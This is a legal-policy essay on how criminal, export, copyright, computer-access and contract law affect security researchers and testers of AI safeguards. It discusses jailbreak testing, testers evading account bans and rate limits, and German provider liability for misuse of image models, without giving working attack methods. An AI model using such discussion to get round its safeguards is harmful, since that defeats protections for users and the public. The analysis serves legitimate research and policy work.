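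Security professionals who monitor criminal forums regularly face this problem. The U.S. Department of Justice gave them guidance in *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (February 2020), to which the Treasury's sanctions office contributed, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Route Fifty's *Cyber researchers get legal tips from DOJ* (2020) reports that the guidance gives considerable weight to intent and context and advises companies to document what they do. However, WilmerHale's *Justice Department Issues Guidance on Online Intelligence Gathering for Cybersecurity* (2020) notes that the guidance covers only federal criminal law and that small changes in the facts can alter the analysis. A researcher who follows the guidance carefully could still face a civil suit or foreign prosecution.

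### AI providers as accomplices

Someone who releases an AI model may be helping strangers commit crimes. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines providers' liability under German law when users generate sexual images of children. Computer scientists wrote a scenario in which somebody downloads a general-purpose image model and misuses it, then varied features such as the safeguards, terms of use and server location. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the variations separately and then resolved their disagreements.

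They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may be an accomplice. That person could be a researcher who published it, an independent developer or a company's legal representative, but not the company itself, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. An accomplice must act intentionally, but in Germany intent includes knowingly accepting a risk. The reckless researcher in the table, who would generally escape liability in Britain and America, could therefore be liable in Germany if a court found that she had accepted the outcome.

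Missing or outdated safeguards may be evidence that a provider accepted the risk of misuse. If state-of-the-art safeguards reduce that risk to a tolerable level, a charge becomes unlikely. The relevant moment is when the user gets access, which for a downloadable model is the time of the download. A researcher who leaves an old model in a permanent archive may therefore become more exposed as safeguards improve elsewhere. If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that person, though the original developer may still be liable. Technical expertise can also count against a provider, because it is less plausible that an expert trusted nobody would misuse the model.

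In the United States, Cox's contractual ban on piracy supported its argument that it had not encouraged any. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that in Germany, a similar ban in an AI provider's terms of use could be used against the provider as proof that it foresaw the crime. Omitting the ban is unlikely to protect a provider, because EU law already requires many providers to assess their risks.

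Liability could either encourage or discourage security research. The study recommends red teaming as one of the safeguards that reduce liability, which gives companies a reason to pay for it. But a provider that learns of actual misuse has to act promptly, and if it decides that a fix costs too much, that decision can itself become evidence, so some managers may prefer not to look for misuse. The same reasoning could apply to our other cases, since a repository maintainer, a paid tester, a member of a chat group or somebody answering an unknown requester might also accept the risk of a crime. The study did not examine these cases, and it concerns an offence that Germany prosecutes unusually broadly.

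This is an interpretation by four lawyers, and other German lawyers might disagree. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. They recall that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached illegal images through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but Germany had no law that settled the question until 2007.

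### Prosecutions of researchers

American prosecutors have used some of these laws to charge people who work in security research. In 2017 the FBI arrested Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who had become famous a few months earlier for stopping the WannaCry ransomware. He later pleaded guilty to two charges, one of them conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to time served. The case was about banking malware that he had written and helped to sell before he was well known, so it is weak evidence about the risks of honest testing.

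In 2019 Virgil Griffith, a researcher who worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave a talk about cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea after the State Department had refused him permission to go. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate sanctions. His lawyers argued that he had presented only general information that was already public, but he eventually pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison. Few researchers would ignore an explicit refusal as he did, but the illegal service he provided consisted largely of explaining technology to an audience.

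Neither man was on trial for testing a system or reporting a flaw in one. The fear that a chat group, repository or paid tester acting in good faith could be liable for aiding and abetting, material support or the British offences comes mainly from how the laws are worded. Sanctions law is the exception, because prosecutors have already treated a technical talk as a service.

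## Offences of sharing information and tools

A helper is usually liable only because of a crime that somebody else commits or plans. Information offences depend less on another person's crime, because making, keeping or passing on the material is itself the offence. They therefore expose a researcher who publishes her method more directly. Her exposure depends on what the law requires her to intend or know, and on its exceptions. Five national laws show how widely these vary.

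| Law | Banned act | Mental element | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3A, UK Computer Misuse Act | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime or, for suppliers, belief that this is likely | None in the section |
| Section 202c, German Criminal Code | Making, obtaining or passing on passwords, or programs whose purpose is data theft | Intent, which in Germany includes knowingly accepting the risk of a crime | None in the text |
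| US copyright ban on circumvention tools | Making or distributing tools mainly meant to get around access controls | None for most civil claims; wilfulness and a financial motive for a crime | Narrow ones for encryption research and security testing |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on explosives and weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | None |
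| Section 58, UK Terrorism Act | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online information useful to terrorists | Knowledge of the kind of information; no terrorist purpose | Reasonable excuse, including academic research and journalism |

### Tools

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act in 2006. It applies to any "article", including programs and electronic data, so a text file of prompts could count. The article must relate to a computer crime, so prompts that make a chatbot write working malware might qualify. Prompts for phishing emails would mostly help with fraud, for which Britain has a separate offence covering tools.

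Security professionals worry most about the ban on supplying a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for crime. Anyone who publishes a good password cracker might believe that. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the author developed the tool solely for crime, whether people can buy it through legitimate channels and whether it has many lawful users. A new red-teaming script would do badly on the last point because it has no users yet. But the best-known convictions involve people who provided services to criminals. In 2018 a court sentenced Goncalo Esteves to two years in prison for offences that included running a service that let malware authors check whether antivirus programs would detect their work.

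Germany's section 202c took effect in August 2007, and many security professionals read it as a ban on their ordinary tools. Before any court had interpreted it, the hacker group Phenoelit took down its German website, and Stefan Esser, who had spent a month publishing vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP, removed his exploit code (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability).

Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, among them the head of a company that tested clients' systems and a university teacher who gave his students analysis tools. In May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints because the section did not cover their work. It reasoned that a program falls under the ban only if its author made or adapted it to commit such a crime and that purpose is outwardly visible. A program's usefulness to criminals is not enough. Even someone who obtains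 real malware commits no offence if he wants it to test a client's system with the client's consent. But the court saw a risk for testers who pass malware to people they cannot assume are trustworthy, and the readers of a public repository are such people.

Prosecutors also declined to charge the editor of the computer magazine *iX*, who had reported himself for distributing a disc of security tools. So for nearly two years the wording deterred people whom the law, as the court read it, did not cover. The practical loss is harder to judge, because copies of many removed tools remained available on foreign servers.

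The American ban on circumvention tools, part of a 1998 copyright law, has a longer record of use against researchers. In April 2001, a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper about defeating digital watermarks on music after the recording industry warned of possible legal action. The team had found the weaknesses in a contest the industry had set up. Felten sued, the industry denied ever intending to take him to court, and the team presented its paper that August.

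In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a security conference in Las Vegas. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions on Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his testimony, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted the company. Sklyarov's case involved a commercial product, so it is weaker evidence than Felten's about academic work, but he still spent weeks in jail and months unable to go home.

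Researchers have an exemption from the separate ban on circumvention, but it does not let them distribute tools. So one researcher may lawfully break a digital lock, but another who wants to check the result has to rebuild the tool. The ban probably fits AI safeguards poorly, because most of them restrict what a model writes, and a court might well doubt that this controls access to a copyrighted work.

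The arrest of a developer can worry people who do quite different work. Park and Albert received questions about liability for published code after the Dutch authorities arrested a developer of Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the origin of cryptocurrency. They think prosecution is unlikely for technology with many realistic uses. They suggest that researchers limit demonstrations so that criminals cannot easily use them on a large scale.

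### Instructions

Congress passed section 842(p) in 1999, after the Justice Department had advised that a ban on bomb-making information should depend on what the publisher intends or knows. Suppose a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent and sends the transcript to its developer. She has distributed information about a weapon of mass destruction, but she commits no offence under section 842(p) because she doesn't want anybody to use it and knows of nobody who plans to. The section also wouldn't cover her if she carelessly posted the transcript online. Congress accepted this gap to leave chemists and journalists alone. Prosecutors use the section against people such as Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who pleaded guilty to distributing instructions for explosives and received 30 months in prison in 2020.

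In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, would apply to the same researcher as soon as she saved the transcript. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, narrowed the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help to terrorists, which excludes things like train timetables. A recipe that does not work may also fall outside the offence, but she might need an expert to tell her so, and she would already have saved the transcript by then.

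She could plead a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has listed academic research and journalism as examples, and once she produces some evidence, prosecutors have to disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant who pleads reasonableness under the Serious Crime Act has a heavier burden. An employee of a testing company is neither an academic nor a journalist, but the list is not exhaustive, so he could argue that his work also qualifies.

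The excuse helps a researcher more at trial than it does in avoiding arrest. In 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham who had downloaded a publicly available al-Qaeda manual for his research, and held him for about a week. They released him without charge and in 2011 paid him £20,000. A researcher who knows of such a case might avoid the subject even if she is sure she would win at trial.

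American law is stricter on nuclear weapons in that the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. The criminal penalties apply only if the person sharing it intends, or has reason to believe, that doing so will harm the United States or benefit another country. Courts have never settled whether the Act can constitutionally restrict independent work. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A tester who got an accurate weapon design out of a chatbot might be unable to lawfully send it even to the company that built the chatbot.

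The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) presented a National Security Bill as part of its response to the Southport attack, in which a teenager murdered three girls in 2024. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Bill would criminalise creating and sharing the most harmful violent material, to stop the spread of content that glorifies, trivialises or normalises serious violence. The Bill would also reform the Computer Misuse Act, as Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports, and campaigners want that reform to include a defence for researchers.

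The offence of creating such material could greatly affect AI testers. A tester who checks whether a video generator will depict a massacre creates the video if the safeguards fail. Whether that is a crime will depend on the mental element and the exceptions that Parliament adopts.

The Bill is easily confused with the Tackling State Threats Bill, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described as a power to designate organisations whose threatening activity has links to a foreign power. That legislation moved faster, and Jarvis (2026) said in *Security Minister's speech at the International Security Expo* that the National Security (State Threats) Act had come into force in July.

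### Export controls

Export rules require a licence to send certain things to certain places or people. Under American rules, showing technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. In December 2013 the 41 states then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software". They were responding to companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Their definition covers software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes data or makes the machine run instructions from outside.

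The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself. This alarmed researchers, because a working exploit usually meets the definition of intrusion software, and a good vulnerability report explains how to develop one. A researcher might therefore need a licence to warn a foreign vendor. Sergey Bratus and three colleagues argued in 2014 that the definition also described techniques common in defensive software. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal.

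Elsewhere the rules were already in force, and some people changed their plans. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the legal complexity of taking exploits out of Japan. In Britain a student at Northumbria University published his dissertation without some of its exploits, partly because of the export rules, although he also mentioned his university's ethics board.

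In December 2017 the members amended the text so that its controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure, meaning reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. A similar exemption covers responses to cyber incidents. The arrangement also excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research. None of these exemptions covers a researcher who privately sends an unpublished exploit to a foreign friend who has no part in the fix. Most prompts for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards probably never met the arrangement's definition of intrusion software, since they neither take data nor make a computer run instructions supplied from outside.

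The United States put its own version into force in March 2022, with a broad exception that does not cover some dealings with governments in countries such as China. According to the law firm Linklaters, Microsoft asked for changes and the Commerce Department refused, citing national security and foreign policy. The firm also saw a conflict with Chinese law, which may require an American company's Chinese subsidiary to tell the authorities about a vulnerability within two days. The 2017 exemption covers most vulnerability disclosure, so Linklaters overstated the rule in describing a licence as necessary for all of it. But the two laws do conflict when the recipient is a ministry that has no role in fixing the product.

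*The Cyber*, a 2017 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, lists export controls among the laws that worry researchers. It also acknowledges that buyers often use intrusion tools against dissidents and political opponents. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group over the alleged sale of spyware to Turkey without a licence. The amended controls still cover that kind of trade, so in this case legislators gave up little by exempting honest reports.

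On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 items, including some related to AI models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not letting foreigners use it through a website or app. It would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

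The draft's exemption for information that is already public protects a researcher who discusses a published technique, but it may not protect one who wants to release a new technique. The American exemption for manuscripts awaiting publication avoids much of this problem.

### China's vulnerability rules of 2021

The best opportunity to measure the effect of an information law also comes from China. Its rules on reporting and publishing software vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A vendor that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry. They also may not publish code that demonstrates an attack or exaggerate a vulnerability's severity, according to the Atlantic Council,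 an American think tank. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that they may tell a foreign vendor about a flaw in its product, but no other organisation abroad.

Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity* notes that the duties of private researchers are less clear than those of companies. Before 2021, reporting to the Chinese government was voluntary. Dakota Cary, an American researcher who obtained a copy of the official reporting form, told The Record that it accepts demonstration code. Chinese researchers can therefore give the state code that they are not allowed to publish.

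Within months the ministry punished a company whose researcher had followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a software component so common that by some estimates a tenth of the world's digital systems were vulnerable. A month later the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. The ministry may have relied on the partnership contract rather than the new rules, but other Chinese companies would almost certainly have taken the suspension as a warning.

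If such rules frighten researchers, foreign vendors should receive fewer reports from China. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) tests this with 24,100 public records from five vendors. These records often credit the people or companies that found each vulnerability. The paper examines three dates: the first draft of the reporting duty in July 2020, the publication of the rules in July 2021, and the day they took effect that September.

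| Vendor | Records | Credits to Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change at any of the dates |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July 2020 |
| Red Hat | 3,307 | No fall at any of the dates; a large one in April 2017 |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change at any of the dates |
| F5 | 335 | None in the whole period |

Microsoft's credits to China stayed low. Scott and colleagues used credits to the rest of the world to predict how many China would have received without a disruption. Their model predicted about 27 a month, but the real average was 11, a fall of 61% (margin of error 37% to 86%). The fall came fourteen months before the rules took effect, however, and one company accounts for nearly all of it. The security firm Qihoo 360 had 691 credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department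 had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. Tencent's credits lasted a few months longer than Qihoo's. Baidu's and Alibaba's had stopped in early 2019.

Scott and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the American listing. They considered whether Microsoft's cuts to some of its bounties were the cause, but the later cut came ten days after the fall, and other companies kept reporting the kinds of vulnerability Qihoo had specialised in. Credits without a named country rose by a similar amount at the same time, so Qihoo or Microsoft may have concealed the source of some reports. If their explanation is right, a trade restriction had a larger visible effect on reporting than a law written for vulnerability researchers. An export listing limits what Americans may send to a company, but it does not obviously forbid the company to send them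 a bug report.

The study could have missed a slow decline, because vendors publish vulnerabilities months after learning of them and the study ended within about a year of the rules taking effect. Its statistical model used one predictor, but the model's developers recommend at least five. Lawfare describes a separate report that found a handful of individuals supplied an outsized share of Chinese contributions to the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Apple, so a few job changes could also look like the effect of a law.

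The most serious limit is that the study counted credits for reporting flaws to foreign vendors, which the rules still allow Chinese researchers to do. It did not count early publications, shared exploit code or conversations with foreign colleagues, which the rules restrict. The stable figures at Apple and VMware show that a vague and threatening law need not stop researchers from making the reports it permits, but they do not show that the restricted activities continued.

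Some evidence suggests that publication fell in China after the rules took effect. The Atlantic Council found that a government-run database of voluntary reports disclosed fewer vulnerabilities, and that its new entries for industrial control systems stopped in 2022. The think tank suspects bureaucratic problems between agencies, so fear among researchers may not be the cause.

Any initial shock from China's 2021 rules had presumably worn off by 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compared vulnerability disclosures before and after the launch of Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to advanced AI, and found that the rules were still in force and unamended. Chinese disclosures did not fall in any channel after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for them. Chinese research can therefore grow under the rules, but without a comparison group the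 paper cannot show how much would have appeared without them.

The rules could do harm even if they deterred nobody, by giving a government early knowledge of unpatched weaknesses. Microsoft linked them to Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and listed five possible examples. Risky Biz News considered the link unproven, since hackers can find such weaknesses on their own.

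### The limits of free speech

American researchers can challenge restrictions on publication in court, with mixed results. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held by two votes to one that source code is speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* never became binding precedent, though another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

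Congress can regulate what code does even when the code is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but held that the ban on circumvention tools targeted its function, not its message. The government therefore only had to show that the ban served a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Although Corley had reported on the program as a journalist, the court upheld an order that forbade him even to link knowingly to copies elsewhere.

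The cryptographer Matthew Green later challenged the same ban because he wanted to publish a book containing code for getting around security measures. The government conceded that his book would not break the law. This protected Green, but someone planning a less academic book could not count on the same treatment. In 2024 an appeals court rejected the argument that the ban is invalid as a whole because it restricts too much speech.

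Instructions in ordinary English have stronger protection, but a publisher can still lose it. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual he had bought from Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, which conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended criminals to use the book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who intentionally assists murder in this way, and Paladin settled before trial. The court indicated that merely foreseeing misuse would usually not be enough to lose that protection.

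These cases give some of their strongest protection to a paper that explains how a safeguard fails. A program that automates the bypass has weaker protection, because a court can regulate what it does. A guide written for fraudsters might have none. The cases help our researcher most if she can wait for a judgment, but Bernstein's dispute lasted most of a decade.

### Pressure without a statute

Officials can also discourage publication informally. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, to warn that presenting papers on cryptography abroad might break export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman's group at Stanford was about to present its work at a conference. The university's lawyers advised him to speak in place of his students, because a professor would be easier for the university to defend. Hellman presented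 the work himself, and the research became public.

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA asked the two AI companies in early December 2026 to stop cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had warned the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. It said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

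The First Amendment offers limited help here. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech but may try to persuade them. Persuasion is hard to tell from coercion when the company depends on the government's goodwill. Six months earlier the US government had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, so the company had reason to take a request seriously even without a law behind it.

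The agency has a reasonable case for caution. Replacing the encryption that banks and hospitals use takes years, and publishing an attack on it before then could permanently expose data. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure. But she argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strongest if others are close to finding the same weaknesses, since a pause would then leave defenders with less time to prepare. If the companies are far ahead, a short delay in publishing does less harm, but defenders still need someone to keep working on replacements.

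## Computer access law, copyright law and terms of service

Some laws never mention sharing but still affect what a researcher can safely share, because they govern how she got her finding. A good report describes the steps she took, so if one of them was unlawful, the report helps to prove it. A researcher who suspects that she broke the law may therefore tell nobody what she found.

The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, tested internet-connected consumer products by taking apart app code, monitoring network traffic and entering values meant to make apps fail. According to New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* (2021), the institute's staff limited which products they tested and which findings they published because they worried about penalties under the CFAA and American copyright law. New America was campaigning to change both laws, so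 it had a reason to emphasize these effects.

People who publish unlawfully obtained information are much safer if they took no part in obtaining it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public issue and somebody else had recorded it. A journalist might rely on that ruling to publish findings that a researcher obtained unlawfully, but the researcher can't.

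### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to deal with computer break-ins. New America recounts that in 1984 a House committee described the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, as a realistic picture of what a home computer could reach. The CFAA bans obtaining information from almost any computer on the internet by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors must show that the access was intentional but need not prove damage. A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, but the maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, which arguably includes testing in the hope of a bug bounty.

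Courts disagreed for years about whether people broke computer access law if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court addressed the question in June 2021, when it overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren by six votes to three. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Justice Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. Under this "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, as she called it, Van Buren's motive didn't matter because he was allowed to use the database.

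In a footnote, the Van Buren majority declined to decide whether only technical limits count as a gate or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. New America nonetheless read the ruling as requiring a technical barrier such as a password. Suppose one company's terms forbid customers to use its chatbot for testing safeguards, while another's provide that anyone who tests safeguards has no permission to enter the service at all. Van Buren's case resembles the first. The second company could argue that its contract had closed the gate to testers.

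Lower courts have mostly resisted that argument when a company relies only on its terms. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a firm that collected data from public profiles, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) held that the ban on access without authorisation probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without an account. But access can still be legally risky when there is no technical barrier. Park and Albert cite cases in which courts found potential liability over a document that anyone with the link could open and over servers configured to accept commands from strangers.

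A direct order to stay away carries more legal weight than general terms of service. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks together, and Facebook users gave it access to their accounts. It kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that this access after the letter was unauthorised even though the users had consented, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

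Anyone harmed by the access, not only the computer's owner, can sue. Since *Van Buren*, some judges have counted only technical harm, such as damaged data, towards the $5,000 loss a plaintiff must show. On that reading, a company whose chatbot merely wrote something embarrassing would have trouble suing under the Act.

### Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act

The British offence is easier to commit. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person is guilty if she makes a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. She need not succeed, so trying a guessed password is enough. The maximum sentence is two years, and the Act gives companies no right to sue.

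Section 1 contains no public-interest defence, so a good motive can persuade prosecutors to drop a case or a judge to pass a lighter sentence, but it isn't grounds for acquittal. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal online and then feared the site was fake. He had entered an altered version of its web address that would have shown him other folders on a badly configured server. The site was genuine and he did no damage, but the judge fined him £400. Glenn Mangham, a student who had earlier helped Yahoo improve its security, copied source code from Facebook's servers in 2011 and said he had meant to tell Facebook. He received eight months in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to four.

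The knowledge requirement gives researchers some protection, because someone who honestly but wrongly believes that the owner agreed to the access does not commit the offence. It is less clear how far the owner's terms limit that agreement. In 2006 the High Court heard the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer at least half a million emails. He was charged under another section of the Act, but that charge also depended on consent. The court held that a company's general willingness to receive emails did not extend to a flood meant to disrupt it, reasoning that the company would obviously have refused if he had asked permission in advance. An AI company similarly invites prompts in general, and a prosecutor could ask whether it would have agreed to the one that got past its safeguards.

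### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of American copyright law bans circumvention tools and also forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to the encryption on a door lock's firmware as well as on a film. According to Park and Albert, most courts hold that a person can break the rule without infringing copyright, and that fair use, which permits copying for purposes such as research and criticism, is not a defence.

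The law itself has exceptions for security testing and encryption research, but the testing exception requires permission from the computer's owner, and Park and Albert know of no defendant who has successfully used either. Most researchers therefore depend on a temporary exemption, which the Copyright Office reviews every three years. The first version, in 2015, covered a short list of devices, and the 2018 version removed the list. It permits circumvention solely for good-faith security research, which must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to make that kind of device, or its users, safer. A researcher who lawfully acquired the device doesn't need the maker's permission.

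A chatbot runs on its maker's computers, which the researcher has not acquired, so she would need their owner's authorisation. If she had that, she would hardly need the exemption. Before the 2024 review, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to study bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported him and asked for it to cover trustworthiness research in general, including tests for discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), written with the academics, listed the obstacles as lost accounts, blocked prompts, blocked outputs and rate limits. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office to stress the value of such research.

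The Office recommended refusal, but mostly for reasons that help researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered three kinds of barrier and concluded that the ban probably didn't reach the ways testers got around any of them:

- **Accounts.** A tester who opens a new account after a ban enters valid credentials, and most trial courts have held that using a valid login is not circumvention. Hacking the login system would be different.
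- **Rate limits.** These require users to refrain from doing something, whereas an access control requires them to supply something, such as a password. A program that waits before trying again is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards.** An almost endless variety of prompts gets through the filters, so the filters do not control access to a work. The system also processes a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around safeguards, in the same way as any other prompt.

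The Office attributed the restrictions on the research to companies' terms of service and their enforcement of them. It found no concrete example of a project abandoned because of section 1201. One study left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, but it reported no trouble testing models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. An artist investigating the image generator Midjourney lost his account, opened two more and finished the project.

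That evidence supports the Office's finding that section 1201 was not the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence that nobody feared the law, because the record consisted largely of published research. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, gave more weight to academics' statements that the law deterred them. It argued that contracts did not settle the matter, because breaking a contract may have milder consequences than violating section 1201. Mistaken fear of a law can stop a test, as happened in Germany after 2007, but an official statement that the ban does not apply can correct the mistake, and the Office provided one. The Office also worried that granting the exemption would imply that similar research outside it was illegal.

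The statement isn't binding on courts, and it doesn't cover every kind of test. The NTIA also asked the Office to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some research on biased or infringing output. The Office declined, partly because nobody had properly requested that change. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, researchers who have to break encryption for purposes other than security probably remain exposed to liability. For example, the exemption covers someone who decrypts an AI doorbell camera's software to look for a flaw that a burglar could use, but it may not cover someone who does so to test whether the camera misidentifies Black visitors more often than white ones.

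In the round now under way, four petitions asked the U.S. Copyright Office to renew the exemption for security research, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports. In October 2026 the Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 7 December as the deadline for evidence supporting new or expanded exemptions. Renewed exemptions will last until October 2030.

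### What a contract can forbid and what a breach can cost

Contracts can forbid security tests that no statute prohibits. Some ban probing a service for weaknesses, and others ban reverse engineering, a term courts are likely to read as covering almost any analysis of how a product works. A website's terms often don't bind a visitor who never had a fair chance to notice them, but they usually bind a person who created an account. Non-disclosure agreements are easier to enforce than standard terms because the parties had a chance to negotiate them.

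Some companies also forbid customers to publish test results. Oracle began doing so in the 1980s after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering measurements of its database. American law now limits such clauses. In 2003 a New York court ruled against the maker of McAfee antivirus software over a clause that forbade reviews without its consent. A 2016 federal law voids standard terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. That law could protect a published evaluation of a chatbot, but it doesn't excuse running a test that the contract forbids or protect the disclosure of trade secrets.

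In the EU and Britain, a lawful user of a copy of a program may observe and test how it works to find out the ideas behind it, whatever the licence says. This may help people who run AI software on their own computers, but probably not people who send prompts to a company's server.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the company's loss. If a researcher paid 20 dollars a month and her forbidden prompts used a few dollars' worth of computing, the loss is tiny. Sometimes the contract fixes a sum, which a court might not enforce. Breaking a condition of a software licence can also end the licence, and the company may then sue for copyright infringement if she keeps using the program. Park and Albert think fair use would probably protect research, however. More often, the company closes the researcher's account.

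A company could try to recover much more by blaming the researcher for losses that followed publication. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the non-profit reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had collected posts in breach of X's terms and that advertisers had left as a result, costing the company tens of millions of dollars. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, though the small non-profit still had to pay for lawyers. He found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech while avoiding the burden of proving defamation. If other courts follow him, a company that sues for breach of contract over a test will usually recover only what the test cost it.

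### Four kinds of test

| Act | CFAA | Section 1, Computer Misuse Act | Circumvention ban | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a public model | Low risk | Some risk if she knows that the owner forbids it | Probably does not apply | Often a breach |
| Testing through an interface after a ban | High risk after a personal warning | High risk | Probably does not apply to a new account | Usually a breach |
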